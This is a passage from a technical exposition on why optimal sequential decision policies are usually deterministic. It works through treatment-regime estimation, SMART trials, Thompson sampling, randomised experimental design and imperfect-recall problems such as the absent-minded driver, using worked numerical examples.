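- Positivity: doctors in the data sometimes give each treatment under consideration, at every history where a regime might use it.

Under these assumptions, f₂(s₂ | h₁, a₁) is the proportion of patients with covariates s₂ among those who had history h₁ and received treatment a₁. The analyst can estimate every f factor this way, multiply by the d factors of any feasible regime and average the outcome. Murphy credits this "G-computation formula", often called the g-formula, to Robins. Dawid and Didelez show that it is a version of backward induction. The recursion evaluates a given regime by averaging over the treatments that regime would give, and finds the best regime by maximising over treatments instead.

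The g-formula can differ from an ordinary regression that adjusts for every covariate. Suppose half of all patients start on each treatment and doctors choose well at the second stage. Starting with B instead of A then raises the success rate from 0.8 to 0.9 among responders and from 0.4 to 0.6 among non-responders. Weighting these gains by the overall response rate of 0.45 gives an advantage of 0.155 for B. The true advantage is 0.12, because B also lowers the response rate, which comparisons within each response group leave out.

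The assumptions are needed to find the best regime, but they do not make it deterministic. For example, suppose half of the patients who do not respond to B have a severe form of the disease, which doctors can see but do not record, and that the doctors mostly switch the severe cases.

| Patients who do not respond to B | Share whom doctors continue on B | Success if they continue | Success if they switch |
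|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 90% | 0.55 | 0.85 |
| Severe | 10% | 0.05 | 0.35 |
| True average over both groups | | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| Success rate in the records | | 0.50 | 0.40 |

Switching is better for both groups, but it looks worse in the records because most of the patients who switched were severe cases. If the other success rates are correct, backward induction on these records selects the regime that starts with B and always continues. The analyst expects this regime to succeed with probability 0.66, but the true probability is 0.54. The estimated and true optimal regimes are both deterministic, but they are different.

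Without sequential randomisation, doctors may also do better than every regime based on the records. Suppose half of the patients with a certain history recover only if they continue, half recover only if they switch, and doctors can tell them apart by an unrecorded sign. The doctors cure all of these patients, whereas any regime that uses only the recorded history cures half. The averaging lemma does not apply to the doctors' choices because they are correlated with the outcome, like the light in the card game, even though they look like fair coin tosses in the records.

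According to Schulte and colleagues, sequential randomisation holds by design in a trial that randomises treatment at every stage, but no one can verify it from observational data.

Wang and Tom list a fourth assumption, that no patient's treatment affects another patient's outcome, which they say may fail for vaccination against an infectious disease. Unlike the other three, this assumption affects whether a deterministic rule is best. Suppose people live in pairs and all have the same history. Vaccination causes each recipient a loss of 0.4 from side effects, and both members of a pair fall ill, with a loss of 1 each, only if neither is vaccinated. A deterministic rule for individuals vaccinates everyone, with an average loss of 0.4, or no one, with a loss of 1. Vaccinating each person independently with probability 0.8 has an average loss of 0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.2 × 1 = 0.36. A person's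 expected loss depends on the rule applied to their partner, so it is not a weighted average of the losses from the two deterministic rules. If a planner could decide for each pair jointly, the deterministic rule of vaccinating exactly one member would have an average loss of 0.2 per person.

A regime estimated from complete records may also be used for patients who arrive partway through treatment. Schulte and colleagues prove that its rules for the remaining decisions are still optimal for these patients, provided that sequential randomisation also holds for the care they have already received. Otherwise, the earlier treatment may reflect information about the patient that is not in the record. For example, if another doctor continued treatment B because a patient's case was mild, that patient's prospects are better than one would predict from the recorded history.

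### Q-learning

In medical statistics, Q-learning means estimating the action values Q(h, a) by regression, starting with the last stage. Wang and Tom illustrate it with 500 simulated patients. Each patient has one covariate at each stage, L₁ and then L₂, and is either treated or not at each stage.

The analyst first fits a regression of the final outcome on the history and the second treatment. In this example, the estimated effect of treating at the second stage is 479.88 − 1.54L₂. This is positive when L₂ is below about 312, so the estimated rule is to treat only patients with L₂ below that value.

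The analyst then replaces each patient's outcome with the regression's prediction under the better second treatment. One patient had an L₂ of 330.79, received treatment and had an outcome of 898.41. The estimated rule would not have treated this patient, and the prediction without treatment is 724.67. Wang and Tom explain that a prediction under the "optimal" treatment can fall below the actual outcome because outcomes vary randomly and the regression model may be wrong.

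Finally, the analyst fits a regression of these predictions on L₁ and the first treatment. The estimated effect of treating at the first stage is 167.13 − 0.82L₁, so the rule is to treat patients whose L₁ is below about 204. With more stages, the analyst would repeat the last two steps.

The average outcome in the data is 999.01. It rises to 1059.36 with the estimated second-stage rule and to 1114.19 with both rules. The two increases, 60.35 and 54.83, are estimates of the average shortfall at each stage when one treats existing practice as a policy.

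At each stage of *Q*-learning, the analyst takes the larger of two predictions for each patient and carries it back to the previous stage. By the theorem, no random choice between the treatments can do better than both of them, so the analyst does not need to search over probabilities as well. *Who will benefit from antidepressants in the acute treatment of bipolar depression?* applies *Q*-learning to a two-stage randomised trial and describes it as an extension of regression to decisions with several stages.

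Taking the maximum makes the earlier regressions harder to specify. Suppose the effect of the second treatment is normally distributed given the first-stage history, with mean μ and standard deviation 1. A doctor who treats only when the effect is positive gains an average of about 0.01 if μ = −2, 0.40 if μ = 0 and 2.01 if μ = 2. A straight line through the first and last values would give 1.01 at μ = 0. So even if a linear regression is exactly right at the last stage, a linear regression at the stage before can be wrong. Wang and Tom describe a remedy called interactive Q-learning, which estimates the distribution of the treatment effect and then averages its positive part.

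### Modelling only the treatment effects

To choose the best treatment, one needs to know only how the treatments differ. If there are two treatments, coded 0 and 1, the action value has the form

Q(h, a) = m(h) + a × C(h),

where C(h) is the effect of choosing treatment 1 instead of 0. The best choice is 1 if C(h) is positive and 0 if it is negative, whatever m(h) is. Advantage learning, or A-learning, therefore models C and leaves m unspecified.

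The method cancels m. At the last stage, the analyst subtracts a × C(h) from each patient's outcome. Among patients with history h, the remainder has mean m(h) whichever treatment they received. The remainder is therefore uncorrelated with a − b(h), where b(h) is the probability that doctors gave treatment 1. The analyst looks for a function C that makes this correlation zero in the data. This requires a model for C and, unless the data come from a trial in which b is known, a model for b. Schulte and colleagues point out that A-learning may be less sensitive than Q-learning to errors in the models.

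Before moving back a stage, the analyst adds to each patient's outcome the estimated shortfall of the treatment the patient received. In the medical example, switching a patient who did not respond to B raises the probability of success from 0.3 to 0.6. The analyst therefore adds 0.3 to the outcome of a non-responder who stayed on B and nothing to the outcome of one who switched. Both groups then have an average outcome of 0.6, the optimal value at that history.

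Murphy models the shortfalls directly and calls them regrets. For a numerical treatment such as a dose, one of Murphy's models is

regret = η(h) × (a − d(h))²,

where η(h) is positive. The regret is zero only at the dose d(h), so the model contains the deterministic rule as one of its parts, and the analyst estimates that rule without a separate maximisation step. The sum of the average regrets and the average outcome in the data gives an estimate of the optimal value, by the same identity as in the backward induction proof.

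Murphy tested the method on a simulated education programme with ten periods. In each period, staff decide whether a child needs special education, and then how much special education or tutoring to give. The best possible average result was 30. Over 1,000 simulated data sets of 1,000 children each, the estimated regimes averaged 29.27. Murphy attributes the gap of 0.73 to using a smooth curve to approximate a yes-or-no rule. Giving every child the same 2.475 units of tutoring in each period averaged 15.98. When the true regrets rose sharply on either side of the best treatment, rather than quadratically as the fitted model assumed, the estimated regimes' average fell to 28.22.

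### Searching among simple rules

Q-learning and A-learning are indirect methods, because they estimate action values or treatment effects and derive the rules from them. Wang and Tom contrast them with direct methods, which estimate the value of each regime in a chosen class and select the regime with the highest estimate.

One way to estimate a regime's value is to use only the patients who received the treatments it recommends, weighting each by the inverse of the probability of receiving that treatment sequence. For example, if doctors chose the treatment at each of two stages by a fair coin toss, about a quarter of patients would match any given deterministic regime, and each would count four times.

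The class often contains only simple rules, such as "treat if the test result is below c" for some threshold c. By the mixture argument, drawing the threshold at random before treatment starts cannot beat the best fixed threshold, if there is one. This holds even when the class excludes the best regime overall.

Wang and Tom report that more flexible methods, including nonparametric Q-learning, can capture highly non-linear relationships and predict well, and that researchers have used them in areas such as mobile health. The resulting deterministic treatment rules are usually hard to interpret, so some newer methods use flexible models for the predictions but express the final rule as a short list or a decision tree.

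For survival times, Wang and Tom mention two targets, the expected logarithm of the survival time and the probability of surviving for a given number of years. The theorem covers both because each is the expectation of a score computed from the patient's course.

### Ties between treatments

A tie between two treatments leaves the optimal value unchanged, whichever one the doctor gives, but it makes that value harder to estimate.

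Suppose two treatments both succeed with probability 0.5 and the analyst has 100 patients on each. By chance, one observed success rate will usually be higher. The higher rate is about 0.528 on average, so it overestimates the optimal value of 0.5 by about 0.028. If the true probabilities were 0.4 and 0.6, the average overestimate would be less than 0.0001, because the better treatment would almost always have the higher observed rate.

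With 10,000 patients on each treatment, the average error falls to 0.0028, but the standard error also falls by a factor of ten. The average error stays at about two-thirds of the standard error however large the sample is. A conventional confidence interval relies on this ratio shrinking towards zero, so more data do not solve the problem.

The cause is that the maximum of two numbers has a kink where they are equal. If one treatment is clearly better, the estimated maximum is that treatment's estimated value, so its error is approximately normal. At a tie, overestimating either treatment's value raises the estimated maximum, but underestimating only one does not lower it. Statisticians call estimation at such points non-regular. The same problem arises when the true difference between the treatments is small compared with the standard error.

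With several stages, the error can also affect which treatment the analyst recommends first. Suppose that after treatment A, both second-stage options succeed with probability 0.5, whereas after B, one succeeds with probability 0.52 and the other with 0.2. Starting with B is better by 0.02. But with 100 patients on each option, the larger estimated success rate averages about 0.528 after A and about 0.52 after B. Q-learning uses these maxima to compare the first-stage treatments, so A looks better on average.

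One remedy is to choose the regime using half of the patients and estimate its value using the other half. The estimate is then unbiased for the value of the selected regime, although that regime may be worse than the best one. In the first example, the expected success rate in the second half is 0.5 whichever treatment the analyst selects.

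## Why trials and learning methods still randomise

Trials randomise treatments even though the best treatment regime need not, because a trial and a regime have different aims. The theorem assumes a decision-maker who knows the probabilities and wants the best results for the current patients. Trial organisers do not know the probabilities, and they accept worse results for some participants in order to estimate them. In the medical example, participants whose treatments are both assigned by fair coin toss succeed with probability 0.525, compared with 0.72 under the best regime.

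### A trial with two random draws

The standard design for comparing dynamic treatment regimes is the sequential multiple assignment randomised trial, or SMART, which randomises the same person more than once. Edelman, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Pharmacists, Medications, and Contingency Management for Targeting Smoking in HIV Clinics*, report one with 323 smokers who had HIV. It ran as follows:

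1. A first random draw gave 163 participants nicotine replacement alone. The other 160 also had the chance to win gift cards whenever they proved that they had not smoked for a week.
2. At week 12, staff checked who had stopped smoking. The 52 participants with confirmed abstinence kept their treatment.
3. A second draw divided 266 of the others. It switched 130 to tablets and gave 136 the rewards, or larger rewards if they already had them.
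4. At week 24, staff recorded how many cigarettes a day each participant smoked.

Two options at each of the two random draws give four regimes. One is "start with nicotine replacement alone, and add rewards if the participant has not stopped by week 12". All four are deterministic, and the draws only determine which of them a participant's record can help to evaluate.

At week 12 the two groups smoked about the same, 4.9 cigarettes a day with rewards and 5.2 without. Among those who had started without rewards and were still smoking, adding rewards led to less smoking than switching to tablets. The regime quoted above had the lowest consumption at week 24. Edelman and colleagues had expected the best result from starting with rewards and switching non-responders to tablets. About a quarter of the cigarette counts were missing at each assessment, so these results depend partly on a statistical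 model for the missing counts.

To evaluate a regime, the analyst again weights participants by the inverse of their chance of receiving the treatments it prescribes. Responders are randomised only once, so they get a weight of two, while non-responders are randomised twice and get a weight of four.

*An experimental design for the development of adaptive treatment strategies* (Murphy, 2005) shows why combining the results of separate trials of first and second treatments can fail. In its invented example, people with alcohol dependence start on either medication or therapy. Half of them lead well-structured lives, and nobody records which half. Whichever treatment came first, non-responders with structured lives do better if the clinic intensifies treatment, and other non-responders do better if it switches treatment. But therapy works much better for people with structured lives, so few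 of them are among its non-responders.

| First treatment | Non-responders with structured lives | Days abstinent after switching | Days abstinent after intensifying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medication | 1/2 | 17.5% | 20.0% |
| Therapy | 1/6 | 15.8% | 13.3% |

The best second treatment therefore depends on the first, even though the first has no direct influence on how well the second works. Results from a separate trial that recruited only people who had failed on medication would lead to the wrong choice of second treatment for people who had failed on therapy. The organisers generally need to observe every sequence of treatments to find the best regime.

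Observing every sequence takes many participants. With two options at each stage, Murphy's formula requires about 68.5/δ² participants to detect a difference of δ standard deviations between two regimes with different first treatments, with 90% power and a 10% false-positive rate. For δ = 0.25, that is 1,097 people. A trial that assigned people directly to one of the two regimes would need only half as many but would provide no data on the other regimes. In *A review of use of external data and update on reporting standards*, the median completed SMART had 360 participants, enough to detect a difference of about 0.44 standard deviations. *Adaptive dietary and exercise strategies for weight loss in Adults with Prediabetes* (Ellison, El Zein and colleagues, 2025) had 83 participants. It found no difference in weight loss between two diets, or between two additions for people who lost little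 at first, but by this formula a trial of that size could miss quite large differences between regimes.

### Records from a deterministic policy

Suppose a clinic starts every patient on A and switches exactly those who do not respond. That policy is the only feasible regime. The clinic's records would look the same whether B worked as in the medical example or never worked as a first treatment. The best regime has value 0.72 in the first case and 0.60 in the second, but the clinic cannot learn which case it is in by treating more patients the same way.

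The clinic could get the missing variation without randomising. It could alternate first treatments between patients, then alternate second treatments within each group, and so observe every sequence. But an analyst would then have to assume that a patient's place in the queue is unrelated to their prospects. This might be false if, for example, a receptionist who knows that the next patient will get A holds back a very sick one. Random assignment removes the need for this assumption, provided that nobody can predict the draw. For this reason, Edelman and colleagues kept the second assignment hidden from participants and staff until the first stage was over.

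### Learning as part of the decision problem

A clinic can also learn from its patients while trying to give them the best treatment. The simplest model of this problem is the two-armed bandit, in which the decision maker repeatedly chooses between two options with unknown success probabilities.

Suppose a clinic treats two patients in turn and wants to maximise the expected number of successes. Treatment A is new, and its success probability is equally likely to be 0.2 or 0.8. Treatment B is familiar, and its success probability is equally likely to be 0.5 or 0.6, independently of A. For the first patient, A succeeds with probability 0.5 and B with probability 0.55. The true probabilities are the same for both patients, so the first outcome gives information about the second.

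These initial chances are the clinic's prior, which Bayes' rule updates to a posterior after each outcome. If A succeeds, the chance that it is the good kind rises to 0.8/(0.8 + 0.2) = 0.8, and its expected success probability rises to 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68.

The posterior contains everything in the history that matters for later decisions, so it can serve as the state. It determines the expected reward of each treatment and the probability of each possible next posterior. Because nothing in this enlarged problem is unknown, it is an ordinary finite-horizon decision problem that backward induction solves.

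| First treatment | Outcome | Probability | A's expected success next | B's expected success next | Best second treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | success | 0.50 | 0.68 | 0.55 | A |
| A | failure | 0.50 | 0.32 | 0.55 | B |
| B | success | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.555 | B |
| B | failure | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.544 | B |

The action values for the first patient are

Q(A) = 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.68 + 0.5 × 0.55 = 1.115,

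Q(B) = 0.55 + 0.55 = 1.10.

The clinic should give A to the first patient, then give the second patient A if the first treatment succeeded and B if it failed. Under this policy the clinic experiments, since A has the lower chance of success for the first patient. Starting with A lowers the first patient's chance of success by 0.05 but raises the second patient's by 0.065. The policy is still deterministic, and choosing the first treatment by a fair coin would lower the expected total to 1.1075 successes.

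### Why Thompson sampling randomises

Many practical learning methods randomise anyway. In Thompson sampling, which William R. Thompson proposed in 1933, the learner draws a set of success probabilities from the posterior and takes the action that would be best if those probabilities were the true ones. The probability of taking each action therefore equals the current posterior probability that it is the best.

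In the bandit example, A is better exactly when its success probability is 0.8. Thompson sampling therefore gives A to the first patient with probability 0.5, and to the second with probability 0.8 if A succeeded on the first and 0.2 if it failed. Its expected total is 1.077, below both the optimum of 1.115 and the 1.10 of a "greedy" clinic that always uses the treatment with the highest current expectation.

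With many patients, the greedy clinic does much worse. B's expected success probability stays above 0.5, so the clinic never tries A and averages 0.55 successes per patient. Someone who knew the true probabilities would average 0.675. Thompson sampling approaches that figure because it keeps trying A until the evidence is strong.

The optimal deterministic policy also explores when exploring is worthwhile, so the need to explore does not by itself explain why trials and learning methods randomise. One advantage of Thompson sampling, which does randomise, is that it takes far less computation than finding the optimal policy. Suppose each treatment's success probability could be anything between 0 and 1, and the state records the successes and failures of each treatment. Before the hundredth patient there are 171,700 possible states with two treatments, and more than 10²¹ with ten. Backward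 induction has to compute a value for every one, whereas Thompson sampling needs only one draw from the current posterior for each patient.

Randomising also helps with later analysis. Suppose A's true success probability is 0.8 and the clinic follows the optimal two-patient policy. It uses A a second time only after a success, so A's observed success rate averages 0.8 × (1 + 0.8)/2 = 0.72, which is too low. Under Thompson sampling, the second patient still has a 0.2 chance of receiving A after a failure. If the second patient receives A, the analyst can weight the outcome by 1/0.2 = 5 after a failure and by 1/0.8 = 1.25 after a success. The weighted second outcome then averages 0.8. This correction is impossible under the deterministic policy, because no patient receives A after a failure and so there are no outcomes to weight. Even with randomisation, the weights grow as a treatment's probability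 shrinks, and the estimate becomes erratic.

Randomising also helps when outcomes arrive late. If ten patients come before the next result, a rule that picks one action for each posterior gives all ten the same treatment, while Thompson sampling spreads them across treatments. A deterministic plan could split them too, but the clinic would have to solve a larger problem to find the split.

In *GO-SMART*, Yang, Cheng and colleagues object that a standard SMART ignores the results from earlier participants and keeps giving inferior treatments, which may make people drop out. They propose a version that adapts to outcomes. In *Adaptive randomization methods for sequential multiple assignment randomized trials*, Norwood, Davidian and Laber also propose an adaptive SMART, using Thompson sampling. They note that adaptive randomisation has proved useful in single-stage trials, especially those with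 many treatments, but that there is little research on its use in SMARTs.

### Whether a Bayesian experimenter should randomise

The bandit argument also applies to an experiment whose only reward comes at the end, when the experimenter estimates an effect or chooses a policy. Given a prior, designing the experiment is the first stage of a decision problem, so some deterministic design is optimal. Bayesians have long held this view, for which *Optimal A Priori Balance in the Design of Controlled Experiments* (2013) cites Savage, as well as Kadane and Seidenfeld.

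*Why Experimenters Might Not Always Want to Randomize* (Kasy, 2016) turned the argument against randomising into a practical proposal. In its example, four people have baseline scores of 0, 1, 2 and 3. A person's outcome is the score, plus 1 if treated, plus noise with variance 1. The experimenter estimates the treatment effect as the difference between the average outcomes of the treated and untreated groups.

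| People who may receive the treatment | Possible assignments | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Any one, two or three | 14 | 3.2 |
| Any two | 6 | 2.7 |
| One of the lower two and one of the upper two | 4 | 1.5 |
| The middle two or the outer two | 2 | 1.0 |

Each error is an average over the permitted assignments, so removing the worse ones lowers it. This follows from the averaging lemma, with assignments as actions. The last two assignments have the same error, so choosing between them by coin toss doesn't increase it. When baseline measurements are continuous, the best assignment is usually unique, apart from swapping the two groups.

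Kasy also argues that the effect remains identifiable, because an assignment based only on recorded characteristics still satisfies the sequential randomisation assumption. That is correct, but in this example no two people share a score, so each score appears with only one treatment. The experimenter has to predict the missing outcome from people with similar scores, and the prior determines how far to trust the prediction. *Using Prior Studies to Design Experiments* (2026) estimates the prior from the results of earlier studies, which makes it less arbitrary. It then optimises the probability of treatment in each group of participants, so its designs can still assign treatment at random.

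### Convincing a sceptical audience

Banerjee, Chassang and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Experimenters*, accept the Bayesian result but doubt that it describes real experimenters, who must also convince regulators, referees or funders. In their model, the experimenter puts weight λ on performance under their own prior and 1 − λ on performance under the least favourable prior in the audience. After the experiment, the experimenter recommends treating everyone or no one.

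When λ is 1, some deterministic experiment is optimal. If every data point is useful, then for almost any prior one deterministic experiment is still the unique optimum when λ is slightly below 1. But for any fixed λ below 1, randomising is better once the sample is large enough. With N participants, a randomised experiment can come within 1/√N of the success rate that full knowledge would allow, while every deterministic experiment falls short of that rate by more than (1 − λ)ξ, where ξ measures how badly the audience's doubts can damage a deterministic design.

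In one of their examples, ξ is 1/8. A sceptic believes that everyone succeeds with probability 1/2 without treatment, and that treatment makes a difference only in one particular half of the population. If treated, the people in that half either all succeed or all fail, with equal chances. If the experiment leaves exactly that half untreated, the experimenter learns nothing about whether to recommend treatment, and the expected success rate stays at 0.5 instead of the 0.625 possible with full knowledge. Every deterministic assignment is open to a doubt of this kind about one treatment or the other. A random assignment will almost certainly treat some people in whichever half the sceptic has in mind. With λ = 1/2, randomising is optimal in this example for any sample above 256.

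The example requires that no two people are alike. If there were only a few types of people, a deterministic experiment could try both treatments on each type. The example also requires the sceptic to choose a doubt before the assignment is drawn. Kasy also considers the worst case, but lets it depend on the assignment drawn, which makes randomising useless.

The same four people show how much the order matters. Suppose the middle two have an outcome of 1 and the outer two −1, with or without treatment. The true effect is then 0, but the estimate from Kasy's preferred design is always off by 2, a squared error of 4. If we instead treat two people chosen at random, the estimate is off by 2 only one time in three and is otherwise exact, so the mean squared error is 4/3. Kallus (2020) proves in *On the Optimality of Randomization in Experimental Design* that, with n people and no knowledge of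 how they differ, fixing the two groups and randomising only which one gets the treatment can be n − 1 times worse than drawing the groups at random.

More recent work suggests that the usual random draw, which in most trials treats exactly half of the participants, is not random enough to minimise worst-case error. Hull (2026), in *Optimal Experimental Design and Estimation when Potential Outcomes are Bounded*, proves that when outcomes have known limits, as with success and failure, a separate fair coin toss for each person minimises the largest possible mean squared error. Any dependence between two people's assignments can increase this error. For 100 people and a broad class of estimators linear in the outcomes, the smallest worst-case error is 0.0100 with separate tosses, 0.0101 when exactly half are treated and 0.0200 when people are paired and one in each pair is treated. Hull adds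 that the figure for pairs is too pessimistic when the members of a pair are alike.

Sudijono, Dobriban and Tchetgen Tchetgen (2026) independently reached the same optimal design in *Sharp Minimax Theory for Randomized Experiments*. They find that with 100 people, the usual method of treating exactly half, chosen at random, and taking the difference in average outcomes has a worst-case error about 40% above the minimum. Nearly all of this gap comes from the estimator, because the best one shrinks its estimates towards zero.

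Many experimenters compromise by drawing several random assignments and keeping the most balanced. Kasy recommends this for finding a nearly optimal assignment, since the best of 500 draws has a better than 99% chance of being among the top 1% of assignments. A post on the World Bank's blog raised the question of whether his proposal was just this familiar practice. Banerjee and colleagues show that with K draws and N participants, the expected shortfall stays below 2√(ln K/N) whatever the sceptic believes. For 1,000 participants this bound is 0.096 with 10 draws and 0.158 with 500, so a moderate search gives up little protection. With 2ᴺ draws or more, the choice is almost deterministic, and a larger sample no longer removes the shortfall.

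## Policies that cannot use the whole history

A decision maker who knows every probability may still be unable to use the whole history, because a disease is hidden, a file is lost, or a hospital wants a rule that uses only two test results. Randomising can then help only if the decision maker might have to decide twice in the same run without knowing which occasion is which.

### A hidden state with nothing forgotten

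Suppose a patient has a certain disease with probability 0.3 and a doctor must decide whether to operate. A patient with the disease recovers with probability 0.9 after surgery and 0.2 without it. For a patient without the disease, these probabilities are 0.6 and 1. If b is the probability of disease given everything the doctor has seen, the patient recovers with probability 0.6 + 0.3b after surgery and 1 − 0.8b without it. Surgery is therefore better when b is above 4/11, or about 0.36.

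The doctor can first order a test, which is positive for 80% of patients with the disease and 10% of those without it. By Bayes' rule, a positive result raises b from 0.3 to 0.24/0.31, or about 0.77, and a negative one lowers it to about 0.09. The doctor should operate only after a positive result. Using the test this way raises the chance of recovery from 0.76 to 0.90.

A belief state is the probability distribution over the hidden states, given all observations and actions so far. After action a and observation o, the new belief is

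b′(s′) = k × P(o | s′) × Σ P(s′ | s, a) b(s),

where the sum runs over the old states s, and k makes the new probabilities add up to 1. The posterior in the two-patient bandit was a belief state about something that never changed. As Hauskrecht (2000), in *Value-Function Approximations for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, explains, a belief about a changing state can serve as the state of a fully observed problem in the same way, so backward induction again gives an optimal deterministic policy.

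The belief can be much shorter than the history. If the test's errors are independent, one positive and one negative result give b ≈ 0.43 in either order, so the doctor doesn't need to remember which came first.

Sinha and Mahajan (2024), in *Agent-state based policies in POMDPs* (partially observable Markov decision processes), reach the same conclusion without using beliefs, by applying the mixture argument to a decision maker who remembers all observations and actions. They also say that people often use less than the full belief because updating it can take a lot of computation and requires a known model.

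Finding the optimal policy is harder still. The value of any complete plan is a linear function of the belief, like the two formulas for surgery, and the optimal value at each belief is the largest of these functions' values. With two actions and two possible observations, Hauskrecht's formula gives at most 2, 8, 128 and 32,768 functions with one, two, three and four stages left. Many are redundant, but identifying the useful ones is also hard.

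### At most once in a run

A decision maker may be unable to tell some histories apart, perhaps because a file was lost. Game theorists call a group of such histories an information set. A policy must use the same distribution over actions at every history in the set.

If no run of a finite problem can pass through the same information set twice, some deterministic policy does at least as well as any randomised one. Piccione and Rubinstein give a short proof in *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall* (1997) and credit the result to Isbell.

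Take any randomised policy, pick one information set, and keep the policy's distributions everywhere else fixed. Let p(a) be the probability of action a at the chosen set. The probability of a run is a product with one factor for each decision and each chance event. Since the run meets the chosen set at most once, at most one of these factors is a p(a). Multiplying each run's probability by its total reward and adding up gives

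v = c + Σ p(a) g(a).

Here c comes from the runs that do not reach the information set, and g(a) comes from the runs that take action a there. Neither depends on the probabilities p(a), so the value is linear in these probabilities. By the averaging lemma, putting all the probability on an action with the largest g(a) cannot lower the value. The decision maker then repeats this at each remaining information set, recalculating c and g(a) each time. The resulting policy is deterministic and has at least the value of the original policy.

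A full history never recurs within a run, so this result includes the original theorem for finite problems.

### Why working backwards may not find the best policy

In backward induction, the action value Q(h, a) does not depend on how the decision maker reached h. But g(a) combines several histories, weighted by the probability of reaching each, so it depends on earlier decisions as well as later ones.

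For example, suppose a doctor gives drug 1 or drug 2, and a colleague who has no record of the choice later gives follow-up 1 or follow-up 2. The treatment succeeds with probability 0.6 if both choose 1, 0.8 if both choose 2, and 0.1 if they choose differently. If both choose 1, changing either choice alone lowers the success probability to 0.1, although changing both raises it to 0.8. The best policy is still deterministic, but improving one stage at a time may not find it.

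van Zuijlen and Antunes (2025), in *Memoryless Policy Iteration for Episodic POMDPs*, develop methods that improve one stage at a time for policies that see only the current observation. They prove that the value never falls and that the method stops at a policy that no change at a single stage can improve. The best order, if all stages cost about the same to evaluate and yield similar gains, is to sweep forwards through the stages and then backwards. With many stages, this needs about half as much evaluation per improvement as sweeping backwards every time.

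If the decision maker forgets only their own actions, a better method is to solve the problem as if those actions were recorded. This works because, under a deterministic policy, they can work out their past actions from the plan. In the drug example, the best follow-up gives 0.6 after drug 1 and 0.8 after drug 2, so the doctor should start with drug 2. The colleague then always gives follow-up 2 and never needs the record. *Computing Maxmin Strategies in Extensive-Form Zero-Sum Games with Imperfect Recall* (Bošanský, Čermák and colleagues, 2016) uses this idea for players whose memory losses can all be traced back to forgetting their own actions.

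However, a plan does not reveal a forgotten test result. *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2023) shows that finding the best policy is NP-hard even if no information set recurs and each offers only two actions. No known method solves every such problem in time that grows only polynomially with its size. Knowing that the best policy is deterministic narrows the search, but may still leave too many policies to compare.

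### Memoryless policies that know the stage

A memoryless policy chooses an action from the current observation alone. If it may use a different rule at each stage, each information set corresponds to one stage and one observation. A run passes through each stage only once, so randomising gives no advantage.

The same holds for a decision maker who remembers the last few observations, or who keeps a short summary and updates it by a fixed rule. The contents of memory then take the place of the observation.

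Cohen and Parmentier (2022), in *Future memories are not needed for large classes of POMDPs*, use this result to compute the best memoryless policy. The problem is non-linear because the probability of being in a state, seeing an observation and taking an action involves the product of two unknowns, the probability of the state and the probability of the action. If every action probability is 0 or 1, linear inequalities can replace these products, and standard integer-programming software can solve the resulting problem.

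Cohen and Parmentier found that in 60% of the problems in a standard library, the best memoryless policy came within 20% of the best history-dependent one. Many researchers have considered memoryless policies worthless because they can be arbitrarily worse than policies that use the whole history. Cohen and Parmentier also propose a compromise that uses the full belief to choose the current action but plans as if all later decisions will be memoryless.

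### Treatment rules that use only some of the record

Treatment rules based on a few covariates are easier to use than rules based on the whole record. For a single decision about whether to treat, *Variable importance measures for heterogeneous causal effects* gives the best such rule: treat a patient if the average effect among patients with the same values of the permitted covariates is positive.

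Suppose the four groups below are equally large, and the clinic may use age but not the result of a blood test.

| Patients | Effect of treatment if the blood test is positive | Effect if it is negative | Average effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older | +0.30 | −0.10 | +0.10 |
| Younger | +0.10 | −0.20 | −0.05 |

The best rule based on age alone treats all the older patients and none of the younger ones. It gains an average of 0.05 per patient, compared with 0.10 for a rule that also uses the blood test. Tossing a coin to decide whether to treat each older patient would halve the gain to 0.025. Randomising cannot recover what the clinic loses by ignoring the test, because the coin is unrelated to the test result.

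With several stages, each stage and each combination of permitted covariate values forms an information set, which no patient reaches twice. The best restricted regime is therefore deterministic, but Q-learning may not find it. In the drug example, suppose that 80% of the patients in the records started on drug 1 and that doctors chose the follow-up by coin toss. The analyst wants a second-stage rule that ignores the first drug. In the records, the success rate is 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.50 for follow-up 1 and 0.24 for follow-up 2. Working backwards, the analyst chooses follow-up 1 and then drug 1, and gets a success rate of 0.6 instead of 0.8.

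In *Simultaneous Feature Selection for Optimal Dynamic Treatment Regimens*, Liu, Wang and Zeng (2025) point out that selecting covariates separately at each stage lets errors accumulate, so they select the covariates for all stages together.

Threshold rules work similarly if the clinic can set a different threshold at each visit. The value is linear in the distribution of any one visit's threshold, so the clinic can replace the random thresholds with fixed ones, one visit at a time, without lowering the value.

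Randomising can help if the clinic must use the same rule at every visit. Suppose a patient visits twice, has a test result of 5 both times, and recovers only if the clinic gives treatment at exactly one visit. With a fixed threshold for the test result, the clinic treats the patient at both visits or neither, so the patient never recovers. If the clinic instead tosses a fair coin at each visit to choose between thresholds of 4 and 6, the patient recovers with probability 0.5.

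### The absent-minded driver

Piccione and Rubinstein's best-known example has the same structure. Before setting out, a driver plans the journey home along a motorway. The first exit leads to a disastrous area (payoff 0), the second leads home (payoff 4), and passing both leads to a motel (payoff 1). The driver cannot tell the two exits apart or remember having passed one.

There are only two deterministic plans. Always leaving earns 0 and always continuing earns 1. If the driver continues with probability q at each exit, independently, the expected payoff is

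4q(1 − q) + q² = 4q − 3q².

This is highest at q = 2/3, where it equals 4/3. A fair coin gives 1.25, which also beats both deterministic plans.

The proof fails because the probability of reaching the motel contains the factor q twice. The value is therefore quadratic in q, not linear, and the best q can lie strictly between 0 and 1. Tossing the coin once in the bar and using the result at both exits does not help, because the expected payoff is then a weighted average of 1 and 0, which is at most 1. The driver needs a fresh toss at each exit, because only then can the two actions differ. A driver who could remember passing the first exit would get home every time and earn 4 without a coin.

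Piccione and Rubinstein also prove a converse. If an information set can occur twice in a run, there are payoffs for which some randomised policy beats every deterministic one. They choose a run that takes two different actions at the same information set, and give it a payoff of 1 and every other run 0. No deterministic policy can produce this run, but a policy that gives every action positive probability sometimes will.

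In general, the value is a polynomial in the action probabilities, with degree at most the largest number of decisions in a run. Tewolde and colleagues show that any polynomial can arise this way, and that finding the best policy can be NP-hard even with a single information set. The best probabilities may also be irrational.

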